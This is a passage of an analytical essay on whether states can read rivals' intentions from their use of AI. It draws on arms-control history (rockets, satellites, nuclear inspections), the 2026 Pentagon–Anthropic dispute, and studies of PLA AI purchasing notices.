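Reports can also share a source. Three newspapers and a think tank may all describe a secret military site based on information from the same satellite company, in which case the whole claim would rest on that company's reading of one picture. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has analysts check how far their conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those items were wrong or misleading.

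### Can anyone know a state's intentions?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks that great powers can hardly ever be confident that another great power is benign, whatever technology they observe. Rosato argued this in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" and summarised the argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Rosato defines intentions as plans about the threat or use of force. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know those plans, and they can lie about them.

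Rosato then reviews the indirect evidence. Sharing an ideology doesn't guarantee peace, since Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. States rarely disarm much, because that would leave them vulnerable and they need a mixture of weapons for different missions. Membership of an institution such as the League of Nations showed little about a state's intentions, because the League could not force powerful members to obey its rules. Past conduct is a guide only while the leaders, their goals and their circumstances stay the same. An aggressor may also pretend to be peaceful, and a peaceful state may try to look fierce to deter others.

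That last point could greatly weaken the ministry's evidence. In the earlier example, hostile states hid half their rehearsals, so only 30% showed the sign. If benign states also staged some rehearsals for show, raising their share from 20% to 30%, the ratio would fall to one.

A later book by Rosato, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, examines cases that look like mutual trust, including Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906 and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. It concludes that the governments were acutely uncertain about each other even then. Its chapter on the opposing view, *Against Optimism*, rejects the idea that many weak clues can add up to a dependable one. That is right about clues with a common cause but wrong as a general rule, because three independent clues that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 27.

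In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article. Glaser and Kydd have argued elsewhere that behaviour can shift beliefs. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Each side then learns something from the risks the other accepts, and a rational state cannot simply assume the worst.

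Much of the disagreement is about the word "confident". Rosato shows that each kind of evidence is fallible, meaning that both kinds of state sometimes produce it, but the ratio can still differ from one. The port rehearsal is fallible too, and it raised the ministry's estimate from 20% to 43%. But a ministry that thinks its rival is 80% likely to be benign needs evidence with a combined ratio of about 25 in the rival's favour to be 99% sure, and it is unlikely to find that much.

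A state may not need to be 99% sure that another is benign before it cooperates. If it starts out 80% sure, one reassuring sign that is three times as likely from a benign state as from a hostile one would make it 92% sure. In the version of Kydd's game where an exploited state loses 9, that is enough to make cooperation the better choice. Rosato may well be right that great powers are seldom confident of each other's intentions, but it doesn't follow that they have to compete.

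Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when the stakes were highest. If about half the players were benign, they were less than 1.5 times as likely as the others to cooperate at the lowest stakes and a little over 5 times as likely at the highest, so cooperation was evidence that a player was benign.

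The players used it less than they should have. At the best level of stakes, two benign partners both cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time. Even when trust began high, the best figure was 54%. Some benign players defected in the first round when cooperating would have earned them more on average. These players later guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

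Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is not a rational response to uncertainty, but that some people do it anyway. Their experiment used students playing for a dollar, and ministers might be more careful or more frightened. It also gave the players the true prior and a list of the other side's payoffs, which no ministry has. Real officials also have their own habits, and *In the Eye of the Beholder* finds that leaders sometimes overlook costly signals and attend to more vivid ones.

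Rosato's stronger reply to Glaser is that one can know a state's goals without knowing its plans. A state that wants only security may try to get it by eliminating its rivals. Scholars with the documents and hindsight still debate whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony, and Rosato thinks the answer would reveal little about what it planned to do. Even if the ministry could establish that its rival wanted only security, the rival might still attack, though the ministry would have ruled out one motive.

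There may also be no settled plan to discover. In a review titled *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Irfan (2023) asks how the intentions of several leaders add up to the intention of a state. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* gives a practical example. China's Communist Party wants "world-class forces", which could mean modern equipment, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or the ability to operate worldwide. Senior officials themselves may not know which, so even a spy with access to every file might find only the same vague phrase.

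### What AI adds if Rosato is right

If Rosato is right, governments cannot read a state's intentions from its AI, but they could not read them from battleships, treaties, elections or railways either. AI would therefore make little difference to how well states can read each other's intentions.

AI could still make rivalry worse in other ways. It may let a hostile state do more damage, and other states may get less warning if civilian models can be converted quickly to military use. Rosato also lists technological innovation among the things that lead great powers to revise their plans, so a state might become hostile partly because AI gave it new options.

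AI could hide more from observers if Glaser and Kydd are right that a state's arms can reveal its intentions. Suppose that a build-up of tanks used to be three times as likely in a hostile state as in a friendly one, and that some of the same military strength now comes from models in ordinary data centres, which are only 1.06 times as likely in a hostile state. For that part of the state's strength, a foreign ministry now has a much weaker sign of hostility. This is more likely to happen with hacking than with missiles, which still need launchers.

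Even a correct judgement about intent loses value over time. Suppose the ministry knows that its rival is benign today, but each year there is a 5% chance of a change of leader or policy that makes it hostile. The chance of at least one such change within ten years is about 40%. The judgement can also become outdated without any change in the rival's goals. In Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026), an exchange about what China wants, critics of an earlier article argue that China's tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities, even if its goals have stayed the same.

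## When have other dual-use technologies hidden a state's purpose?

Armed forces and businesses shared technologies long before AI, and outsiders could sometimes tell the military versions apart. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined every technology that modern states have used to arm themselves and asked why some were easier to limit by agreement than others. A government will seldom sign a limit if it could not recognise a breach. Arms control agreements are therefore useful evidence of how well states can read a rival's aims, although reaching an agreement is not the same as reading those aims correctly.

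### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe score each technology's distinguishability as high or low, based on four attributes. The first is its physical characteristics. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, while lethal microbes are too small to see. The second is the development pathway, or whether military and civilian versions are made with the same equipment and methods. The third is deployment, since soldiers may keep and operate a technology differently from civilians. The fourth is how quickly an owner could convert the civilian version to military use.

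Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It has two attributes: the range of uses and the cost of each extra unit, which matters because cheaper technologies spread more widely. Vaynman and Volpe score the military and civilian sides separately. For example, armies use artillery for many missions, but its civilian role, avalanche control, is small.

When a technology's attributes point to different conclusions, its score depends on a case-by-case judgement about which attribute matters most. That is sensible, but it could bias scores towards results that support the theory.

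### What inspectors learn by accident

Integration matters because of a trade-off between detection and disclosure. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to agreements is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on checking limits on AI, that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did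 not ban underground tests.

The more widely a state uses a technology, the more an inspector learns by accident. Vaynman and Volpe imagine a treaty against armed drones. An inspector visits a civilian drone factory to confirm that it isn't making armed drones, and learns something about its power systems, which a commercial rival would like to copy. The inspector also learns how many military drones the country could build in a war, which would help an enemy choose targets.

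A state that bars inspectors from a drone factory may be hiding armed drones, or it may only be protecting the rest of its drone industry. Benign states have as much reason to protect their industry as hostile ones do, so a refusal is fairly weak evidence of hostility when the technology is highly integrated.

### Twenty-nine episodes

The study covers 24 technologies. Five of them changed so much that Vaynman and Volpe split each into two periods, which makes 29 episodes in four zones:

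| Zone | Episodes | Includes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permissive:** easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements on both |
| **Detection problem:** hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, rockets before 1970 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons. Talks on early rockets failed. None on early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
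| **Disclosure problem:** easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery | Some agreement in every case, with limited inspections or none |
| **Dead zone:** hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 | No agreement on four. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance |

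By their scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

Whether states reached agreement seems to have depended mostly on distinguishability. They reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where outsiders could easily tell military from civilian versions, and in only four of the 11 where outsiders could not. Among the distinguishable technologies, integration affected how states checked compliance more than whether they agreed. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because intelligence services could recognise large guns and heavy armour in a shipyard.

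These totals somewhat overstate the support for the theory. The bar for an agreement is low: in three of the 18 episodes victors imposed the terms on a defeated country, and some of the other agreements were local, such as the Korean armistice. The scoring of failures is also inconsistent. The lack of any agreement on motor vehicles counts as strong support, while the same lack for early firearms counts as neutral. Yet the summary of results records no attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles, and the lack of limits on military lorries can be explained without a theory of inspection.

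The technologies that changed zone are better evidence, because the same governments were dealing with the same rivals before and after.

### How rockets became easier to read

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities but could not separate the space programme from the missile programme. Analysts wrote that the two used "the same boosters and launching facilities".

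In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect civilian launch sites as well as military ones, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. Washington had not settled its own position. The State Department's *Summary of Actions*, from a meeting of senior officials that year, lists open questions about launcher controls, limits on prototype testing and whether spot inspections needed aerial surveillance.

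Space launchers and military missiles then became less alike because their users had different needs. Space missions needed to lift heavier loads, so the launchers became larger. They kept using liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment. The military began putting its missiles in hardened underground silos in the late 1960s.

The CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate* of March 1967 reported that until mid-1965 every major Soviet space mission had used a military booster with extra stages on top. Analysts believed that the booster for the Proton satellites would be the first to serve only in space, though they thought it might have begun as a carrier for a 100-megaton bomb.

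By 1971, according to Vaynman and Volpe, American intelligence could easily tell the missiles from the space launchers. In the arms talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit long-range missiles.

Better spy satellites are an obvious rival explanation, favoured by Vaynman's earlier article with Coe, among others. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the analysts of 1971 pointed to differences in the rockets themselves and in how the Soviets developed them. Their answer is convincing about the missiles but understates how much the space programme still depended on the military. The CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1969) records that the Soviets were using the SS-9, an intercontinental missile, as a space launcher. The CIA's *Soviet Space Programs* (1973) adds that all satellites for practical purposes such as communications, civilian or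 military, still relied on military boosters, bases and personnel.

Missile and satellite boosters had only partly diverged. An SS-9 on a launch pad might be carrying a satellite, but nobody had a civilian reason to keep one in a hardened silo. A missile in a silo was therefore unmistakably a weapon, and those were the missiles negotiators needed to count. But an American analyst who could count the silos still didn't know whether Moscow meant the missiles to deter an attack or to carry one out.

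### Satellites and the Space Shuttle

By contrast, satellites in the 1960s did only a few jobs, and the military ones looked and behaved differently from the civilian ones. The Soviet Union gave many missions the same uninformative name, Cosmos, but analysts could infer a good deal about their purpose from their orbits and launch sites (Richelson, 2015, *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program*). American officials were confident enough to accept the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars nuclear weapons from orbit, without any provisions for verifying compliance.

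Satellite technology moved from the easiest zone to the hardest. In the 1970s satellites became able to do military or civilian work from similar orbits, and the superpowers developed spacecraft that could dock with others. A craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for ordinary operations, and shipping companies and surveyors began to use them too.

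Soviet researchers struggled to work out the purpose of the American Space Shuttle. NASA, the civilian space agency, promoted it as a cheap way to reach orbit, but the researchers calculated that it would save no money. They also noticed that it could bring 14.5 tonnes back to Earth, and that the US Air Force planned to launch it from a base in California. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*, two mathematicians, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, concluded in 1976 that it was probably a bomber or a spy craft. In their scenario, it would dive towards Moscow on its first orbit, drop a nuclear weapon and fly home. They considered its civilian missions "good cover". They did not account for its cargo doors, which were on top and could not open during re-entry.

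Another institute inferred from similar figures that the shuttle would instead carry experimental laser weapons into orbit and bring them back for adjustment.

The Soviet researchers were right to doubt the Shuttle's promised savings. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* concludes that the Americans had deceived themselves about them. But the Soviets mistakenly treated a bad business case as proof of a hidden weapon, without considering that NASA might be wrong. Their suspicion wasn't absurd, since the Pentagon was going to be an important customer and the Air Force had shaped the design. The Soviet Union also had no civilian space agency, which may have made NASA look like a front to Soviet experts.

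Moscow approved its own shuttle, Buran, on 17 February 1976, in a decree that listed countering the adversary's military use of space first among its aims. Popular accounts attribute the decision to the mathematicians' study, but the study's first version appeared nine days after the decree, so the suspicion already existed. Buran flew once, without a crew, in 1988, after taking up a significant share of the Soviet space budget for about a decade.

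The American space shuttle also complicated talks on anti-satellite weapons, which failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked that any ban cover the shuttle. The Americans said they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The Americans had similar fears about Soviet satellites. In June 1979 the two governments signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles, while the satellite talks made little progress. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan didn't end the period of better relations until that December, so it can't explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other stalled.

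In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help but could reveal too much about American space systems.

This closely fits the trade-off, but the administration had another reason to dislike a ban. Richelson describes a CIA study from the previous year, in which analysts expected an American anti-satellite weapon due in 1987 to threaten most Soviet reconnaissance satellites. A government developing such a weapon might have used the difficulty of verification as an excuse to oppose a ban. Vaynman and Volpe rely on what officials wrote, so it is hard to tell from their evidence whether the difficulty was real or an excuse.

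### Why states let inspectors into reactors

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and nuclear technology does badly on all four attributes of distinguishability. States nevertheless accepted international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to low integration, since a visitor to a reactor learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors sent by Moscow would steal nuclear know-how, but they mentioned no wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. Other scholars put more weight on pressure from the superpowers, which could well have mattered as much.

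### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign that a system was military would probably be hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse, because many of their other weapons and products would rely on similar AI. Vaynman and Volpe call the challenges "insurmountable" and suggest governments try to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities.

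The argument is plausible, but Vaynman and Volpe's data don't cover AI. Their study includes only technologies that can themselves be weapons or carry them. It leaves out components such as microprocessors, technologies that improve other weapons, support functions such as communications, and methods of manufacture. They describe AI as "an enabling technology", the sort of technology their rule excludes.

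The rule makes sense because including the excluded technologies would have made the theory look stronger than it is. Most of them would count as hard to distinguish and widely used, and no agreement limits them, but states would gain little from limiting them anyway. The lack of a treaty against electricity, for example, is not due to a shortage of inspectors.

The forecast therefore extends a pattern from five episodes to a kind of technology that the study excluded. How well the pattern fits depends on how the AI is used. Vaynman and Volpe count tools for attacking networks as weapons, and the models that broke into simulated company networks in 2026 come close to that description, but a model that plans supply convoys is more like electricity.

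"Insurmountable" is also too strong for the evidence. One of the five episodes produced the Biological Weapons Convention, though it is hard to enforce. Elsewhere, states have made progress by limiting a small part of a technology. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons for most of its members but lets them enrich uranium under inspection.

Daley thinks that the computing behind the most advanced models "sits uneasily between" missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, which isn't. Outsiders can detect a large training run but not its purpose, so the comparison is more encouraging for a treaty on the size of training runs than for anyone trying to work out what they are for.

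### What a divergence would look like for AI

AI would follow the same path as rockets only if military and civilian users wanted such different things that they built separate systems. Armies do have some special needs, such as systems that keep working when an enemy jams communications and computing sites that can survive an attack. If those needs came to dominate, observers might see hardened data centres on military bases, chips that no business would buy, and military models trained from scratch on secret data.

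The software inside drones and missiles may already be becoming specifically military, but for work done in data centres, armies probably have more reason to use commercial models. These improve so quickly that an army that insisted on building its own would risk falling behind.

AI models pose a further problem because they can be copied. A rocket deployed as a missile cannot be used by the space programme, but an army can run a model in a bunker while a company sells the same model to banks. Finding the bunker would reveal one military use, but it would not show whether a commercial data centre was purely civilian.

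The Soviet programmes also went on sharing boosters, but this mattered less for arms control, presumably because a large rocket on an open pad is a poor substitute for a missile in a silo. AI's dual use would likewise matter less only if civilian models did military work badly or took a long time to convert. That could happen with missile-guidance software, but it is much harder to imagine for hacking.

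## Do military contracts, classified data and security accreditation reveal weapons use?

An army can hardly adopt a commercial AI model without creating paperwork, even if it builds nothing visible to satellites. It has to buy or download the model, get permission to put sensitive data into it, install it on a military network and tell staff what they may do with it. Some of this paperwork becomes public, in the United States through press releases, lawsuits and newspapers, and in China mostly through notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) posts online to attract bidders.

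### From contract to weapon

The contract is the easiest step to see. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend on each award, so the four awards could total $800 million or far less.

The announcement was vague about what the models would do. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning systems that carry out a chain of tasks, for a variety of missions. The office's head, Doug Matty, spoke of using commercial AI in the "warfighting domain as well as intelligence, business, and enterprise information systems", which covers tasks as different as choosing targets and paying invoices. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) correctly cites the awards as evidence that the US government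 wants AI for military uses, but they can show little beyond that.

A contract can also come after the use has started. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an appeals court order that dates the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in "various military operations" to 2024. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic its own contract at least six months later. The earlier clue was a commercial partnership with Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers. In November 2024 the two companies announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude on Palantir's platform.

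Next comes accreditation, official approval for a computer system to hold data of a given sensitivity. The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "impact levels":

| Level | Data the service may hold | What an AI model might do there |
|---|---|---|
| **IL2** | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Draft a recruitment advert |
| **IL4** | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but needs protection | Summarise personnel records |
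| **IL5** | More sensitive unclassified information, including some from national security systems | Plan deliveries of spare parts |
| **IL6** | Classified information up to Secret | Summarise intelligence, compare options for a strike, or write a routine email |

The Pentagon merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours years ago, and Top Secret systems need a separate approval. The Defense Information Systems Agency approves a service for a given level. The official responsible for a military system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and, if so, grants an "authority to operate". Companies like to advertise the agency's approval to attract customers, but the press seldom reports an authority to operate.

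Accreditation shows what level of data a system may handle, which is a poor guide to the system's purpose. Officers use Secret networks for email and meetings as well as war plans, and even a list of broken aircraft may be secret because it could help an enemy. Weapons use doesn't always require high accreditation either, since an army could pick targets from commercial satellite images without using classified data. Accreditation is better for ruling out uses. An observer who trusts the approvals can infer that a service approved only for IL4 is not processing Secret target lists.

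When a model runs on a classified military network with no link to the internet, its developer loses much of its ability to watch for misuse and may know little more than the public does about how the model is used.

Fine-tuning on classified data is even harder to see. A model can repeat parts of its training data, so the army has to treat the new weights as classified too, and outsiders can't see how the military copy develops after that. Researchers sometimes reveal this work in publications. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted foreign and Chinese language models into specialised ones for intelligence work. But training on classified data doesn't show a warlike purpose, since an army might fine-tune a model on classified repair logs so that mechanics can ask it questions.

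After that, the army may connect the model to sensors or weapons, test the result and write rules for using it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required senior officials to review most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before deployment. It exempted some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The directive is public, but the reviews generally are not. Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should fight, may lag behind practice. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that a promise in the PLA's newspaper, that AI will not take over from commanders, can be kept.

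The delays below are rough estimates, and for any one programme they could be much longer:

| Step | What outsiders can see | How late | Benign explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | The supplier, a price limit and a vague purpose | The same day, or never if the army buys through someone else | Most large organisations buy AI |
| **Accreditation** | How sensitive the data may be | Weeks or months | Office work with sensitive files |
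| **Classified network** | A company announcement, or an order for servers | Months | Email, translation and summaries |
| **Fine-tuning** | Research papers and job adverts | A year or more, if ever | Military jargon and repair logs |
| **Sensors or weapons** | New equipment, but not its software | Often not before an exercise or a war | Air and missile defence |
| **Testing** | Some trials, few results | Months or years | Checking that a system is safe |
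| **Doctrine** | Published rules | Years, and practice may differ | Every army needs rules |

There is less evidence in the middle of the table, between the purchase and the appearance of new equipment, which is when an office tool would become part of a weapon.

### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

Outsiders learned more about American military AI from a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic than from the 2025 announcement. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had cut its restrictions from 25 pages to those two, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US AI arms race* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

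The government invoked a rarely used supply-chain law instead of letting the contract run down in the ordinary way, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from dealing with it, even on civilian work. The Department of War ended its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

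On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. xAI had reportedly reached its own agreement a few days earlier. OpenAI said its agreement included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it did, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier having the power to enforce them.

In mid-July several of the largest defence contractors received a letter from the Air Force telling them to remove Anthropic products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. *US AI arms race* adds that they risked losing Pentagon business if they didn't. About a month later they heard that they did not have to remove the products immediately, though the litigation could change this too.

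The courts then split over the government's two designations, which it had made under different laws. The California court, which had called the government's record of reasons "slim", set one aside on 27 August. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

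The Pentagon's hard fight over autonomous weapons suggests that it wants to keep the option of letting Claude fire them, but it gives a foreign ministry fairly weak evidence of a plan to do so. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) gives another explanation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. If a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, the armed forces cannot be sure that a vital tool will work when they need it. An army that meant only to defend its own coast would have the same worry.

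The letter to contractors, which mentions weapons, shows that the Air Force thought Anthropic's products might have reached weapons software somewhere in its supply chain. It doesn't show that Claude was running inside a weapon, because an engineer may have used Claude only to write or check part of the code, as one might for a household appliance. The finished weapon would then contain no language model.

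A complete victory for Anthropic would not have reassured other countries very much either. Its two exceptions covered fully autonomous weapons, which can be used defensively to shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, and surveillance of Americans, which threatens Americans rather than other countries. Even with both exceptions in place, the Pentagon could have had Claude help choose targets in any kind of war, provided that a person kept control of the weapon.

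The dispute also showed how little the Pentagon understood about the inner workings of the model it was buying. During the appeal, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). According to Lawfare, the government worried that Anthropic might have built undisclosed guardrails into its products. A foreign spy who stole the Pentagon's copy would have the same difficulty understanding the model, and would still need to find out what instructions the Pentagon intended to give it.

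Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) kept testing Anthropic's Mythos under an exemption from the ban. *US AI arms race* describes the agency using it to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is unusually good evidence of use because it identifies the agency, the model and some of the targets. An observer in Beijing could fairly conclude that the United States is preparing to break into Chinese networks, but would still have to guess the purpose, as with other break-ins.

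### What Chinese purchasing notices show

China has had no public dispute of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from the PLA's purchasing notices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared American and Chinese notices from April to November 2020 across seven categories, from maintenance and logistics to automatic target recognition.

Two larger studies from the centre cover only China, in 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who won the contracts, and *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA asked for. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) adds later requests that name particular models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*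 focuses on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. The newest evidence is a joint report in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) gives the report's findings on purchasing.

| Study | Sample and period | Main finding | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
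| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 AI-related contract awards, 2023–24 | State-owned firms and defence institutes lead, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners report no state ownership | Secret contracts, and a batch from January to April 2023 |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests, 2023–24 | The PLA wants AI in every domain of war, with an emphasis on finding ships and countering American satellites | No classified requests or major weapons, no totals by task, no word on which projects worked |
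| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of notices from about three years to April 2026 | Requests for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and hundreds for American-designed hardware | The scale of actual use |
| Jamestown Foundation | Dozens of notices naming DeepSeek, over six months of 2025 | Private firms won most of the contracts | Only notices that are publicly available |
| House committees, via IANS | Notices from October 2024 onwards | Requests for named commercial models for office, medical, command and cyber-training work | No live operation |

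The sums are small compared with China's military budget, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. Of the 2,857 awards, 2,090 state a value, totaling $535.5 million, or an average of about $256,000. Many requests allow only three to six months for the work, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and expects some projects to fail. Purchases are growing, though perhaps not dramatically. McFaul and colleagues count 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a 16% rise, but the increase between those counts is 20%.

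Totals like these depend heavily on what the researchers count as AI. The two Georgetown studies include driverless vehicles, virtual reality and data collection. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), from a company that sells data on China, searched more than 850,000 PLA purchasing records since 2020 for words meaning "smart" and "intelligence" and reported 1,617 tenders. Jamestown estimates that the PLA's platform carries around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, the platform would match Datenna's whole collection in about five weeks, so either the two are counting different things or one of them is wrong. The minister can therefore learn very little from a headline that the PLA has issued "thousands" of AI requests until someone explains how they were counted.

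A request also does not show that a working system exists. Probasco and colleagues say that they cannot tell which proposals the PLA adopted. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying those models", which requests cannot prove, although they concede elsewhere that they cannot make comprehensive claims about adoption. Their article argues for tighter limits on chip exports, and the House committees want to restrict Chinese models in the United States. Both aims give the writers a reason to pick the most alarming notices, though they do not make the notices false.

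Some of the evidence may overlap. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice for a cyber range, a place to practise attacking and defending computer networks, with DeepSeek providing "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House report quotes the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July. The notices may be two stages of one project, in which case counting them separately would count the same evidence twice.

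Independent checks help, but they have been partial. In a story carried by BusinessWorld in October 2025, Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders and Qwen in one, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. Research papers provide evidence that doesn't depend on the purchasing platform. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which they could do without either company selling anything to the PLA.

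The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without a contract with DeepSeek, because it can download an open model and pay another firm to install it. Jamestown's example is 100 Trust, a hardware company that won one of the largest contracts. A search for contracts between China's leading AI developers and its army could therefore find nothing even if the army used their models every day.

The House committees also reported a more direct link, in that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited the Beijing headquarters of the developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Such visits are probably more likely if the bureau uses or wants Zhipu's models, so they are some evidence of military interest. They are poor evidence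 of hostile intent, because American developers also talk to the NSA.

### Office work, targeting and aggression

This evidence leaves no serious doubt that both armed forces use, or are trying to use, commercial AI. One reliable contract notice is enough to show that an army wants a model, and each country has produced many. But nearly all large armies want AI, so this finding is about as likely whatever a rival intends, and it is little help in judging those intentions.

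Office work is easier to tell from fighting when the notices describe the job. In October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu's models for an office network, and a later notice requested DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. Both are clearly office work. At the other extreme, Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and McFaul and Bresnick found one for a DeepSeek system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles.

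Many requests fall between the two. A notice of January 2026 sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run Qwen and DeepSeek. The system might help generals plan operations or help staff circulate memos. In August 2025 a PLA unit ordered a single DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. Translation and document writing are office work. Flight path analysis and image comparison could help find a target, but air traffic controllers and mapmakers do similar work. The American awards are just as mixed, since Matty mentioned both warfighting and business systems.

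Even clear evidence that a state uses AI for targeting shows little about whether it would start a war. Probasco and colleagues list foreign systems that resemble the decision aids the PLA wants, including America's Maven, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta. Ukraine was fighting off an invasion and wanted help with the same tasks as the other militaries. The PLA also wants these aids because it distrusts the judgement of many of its officers and hopes that software will compensate.

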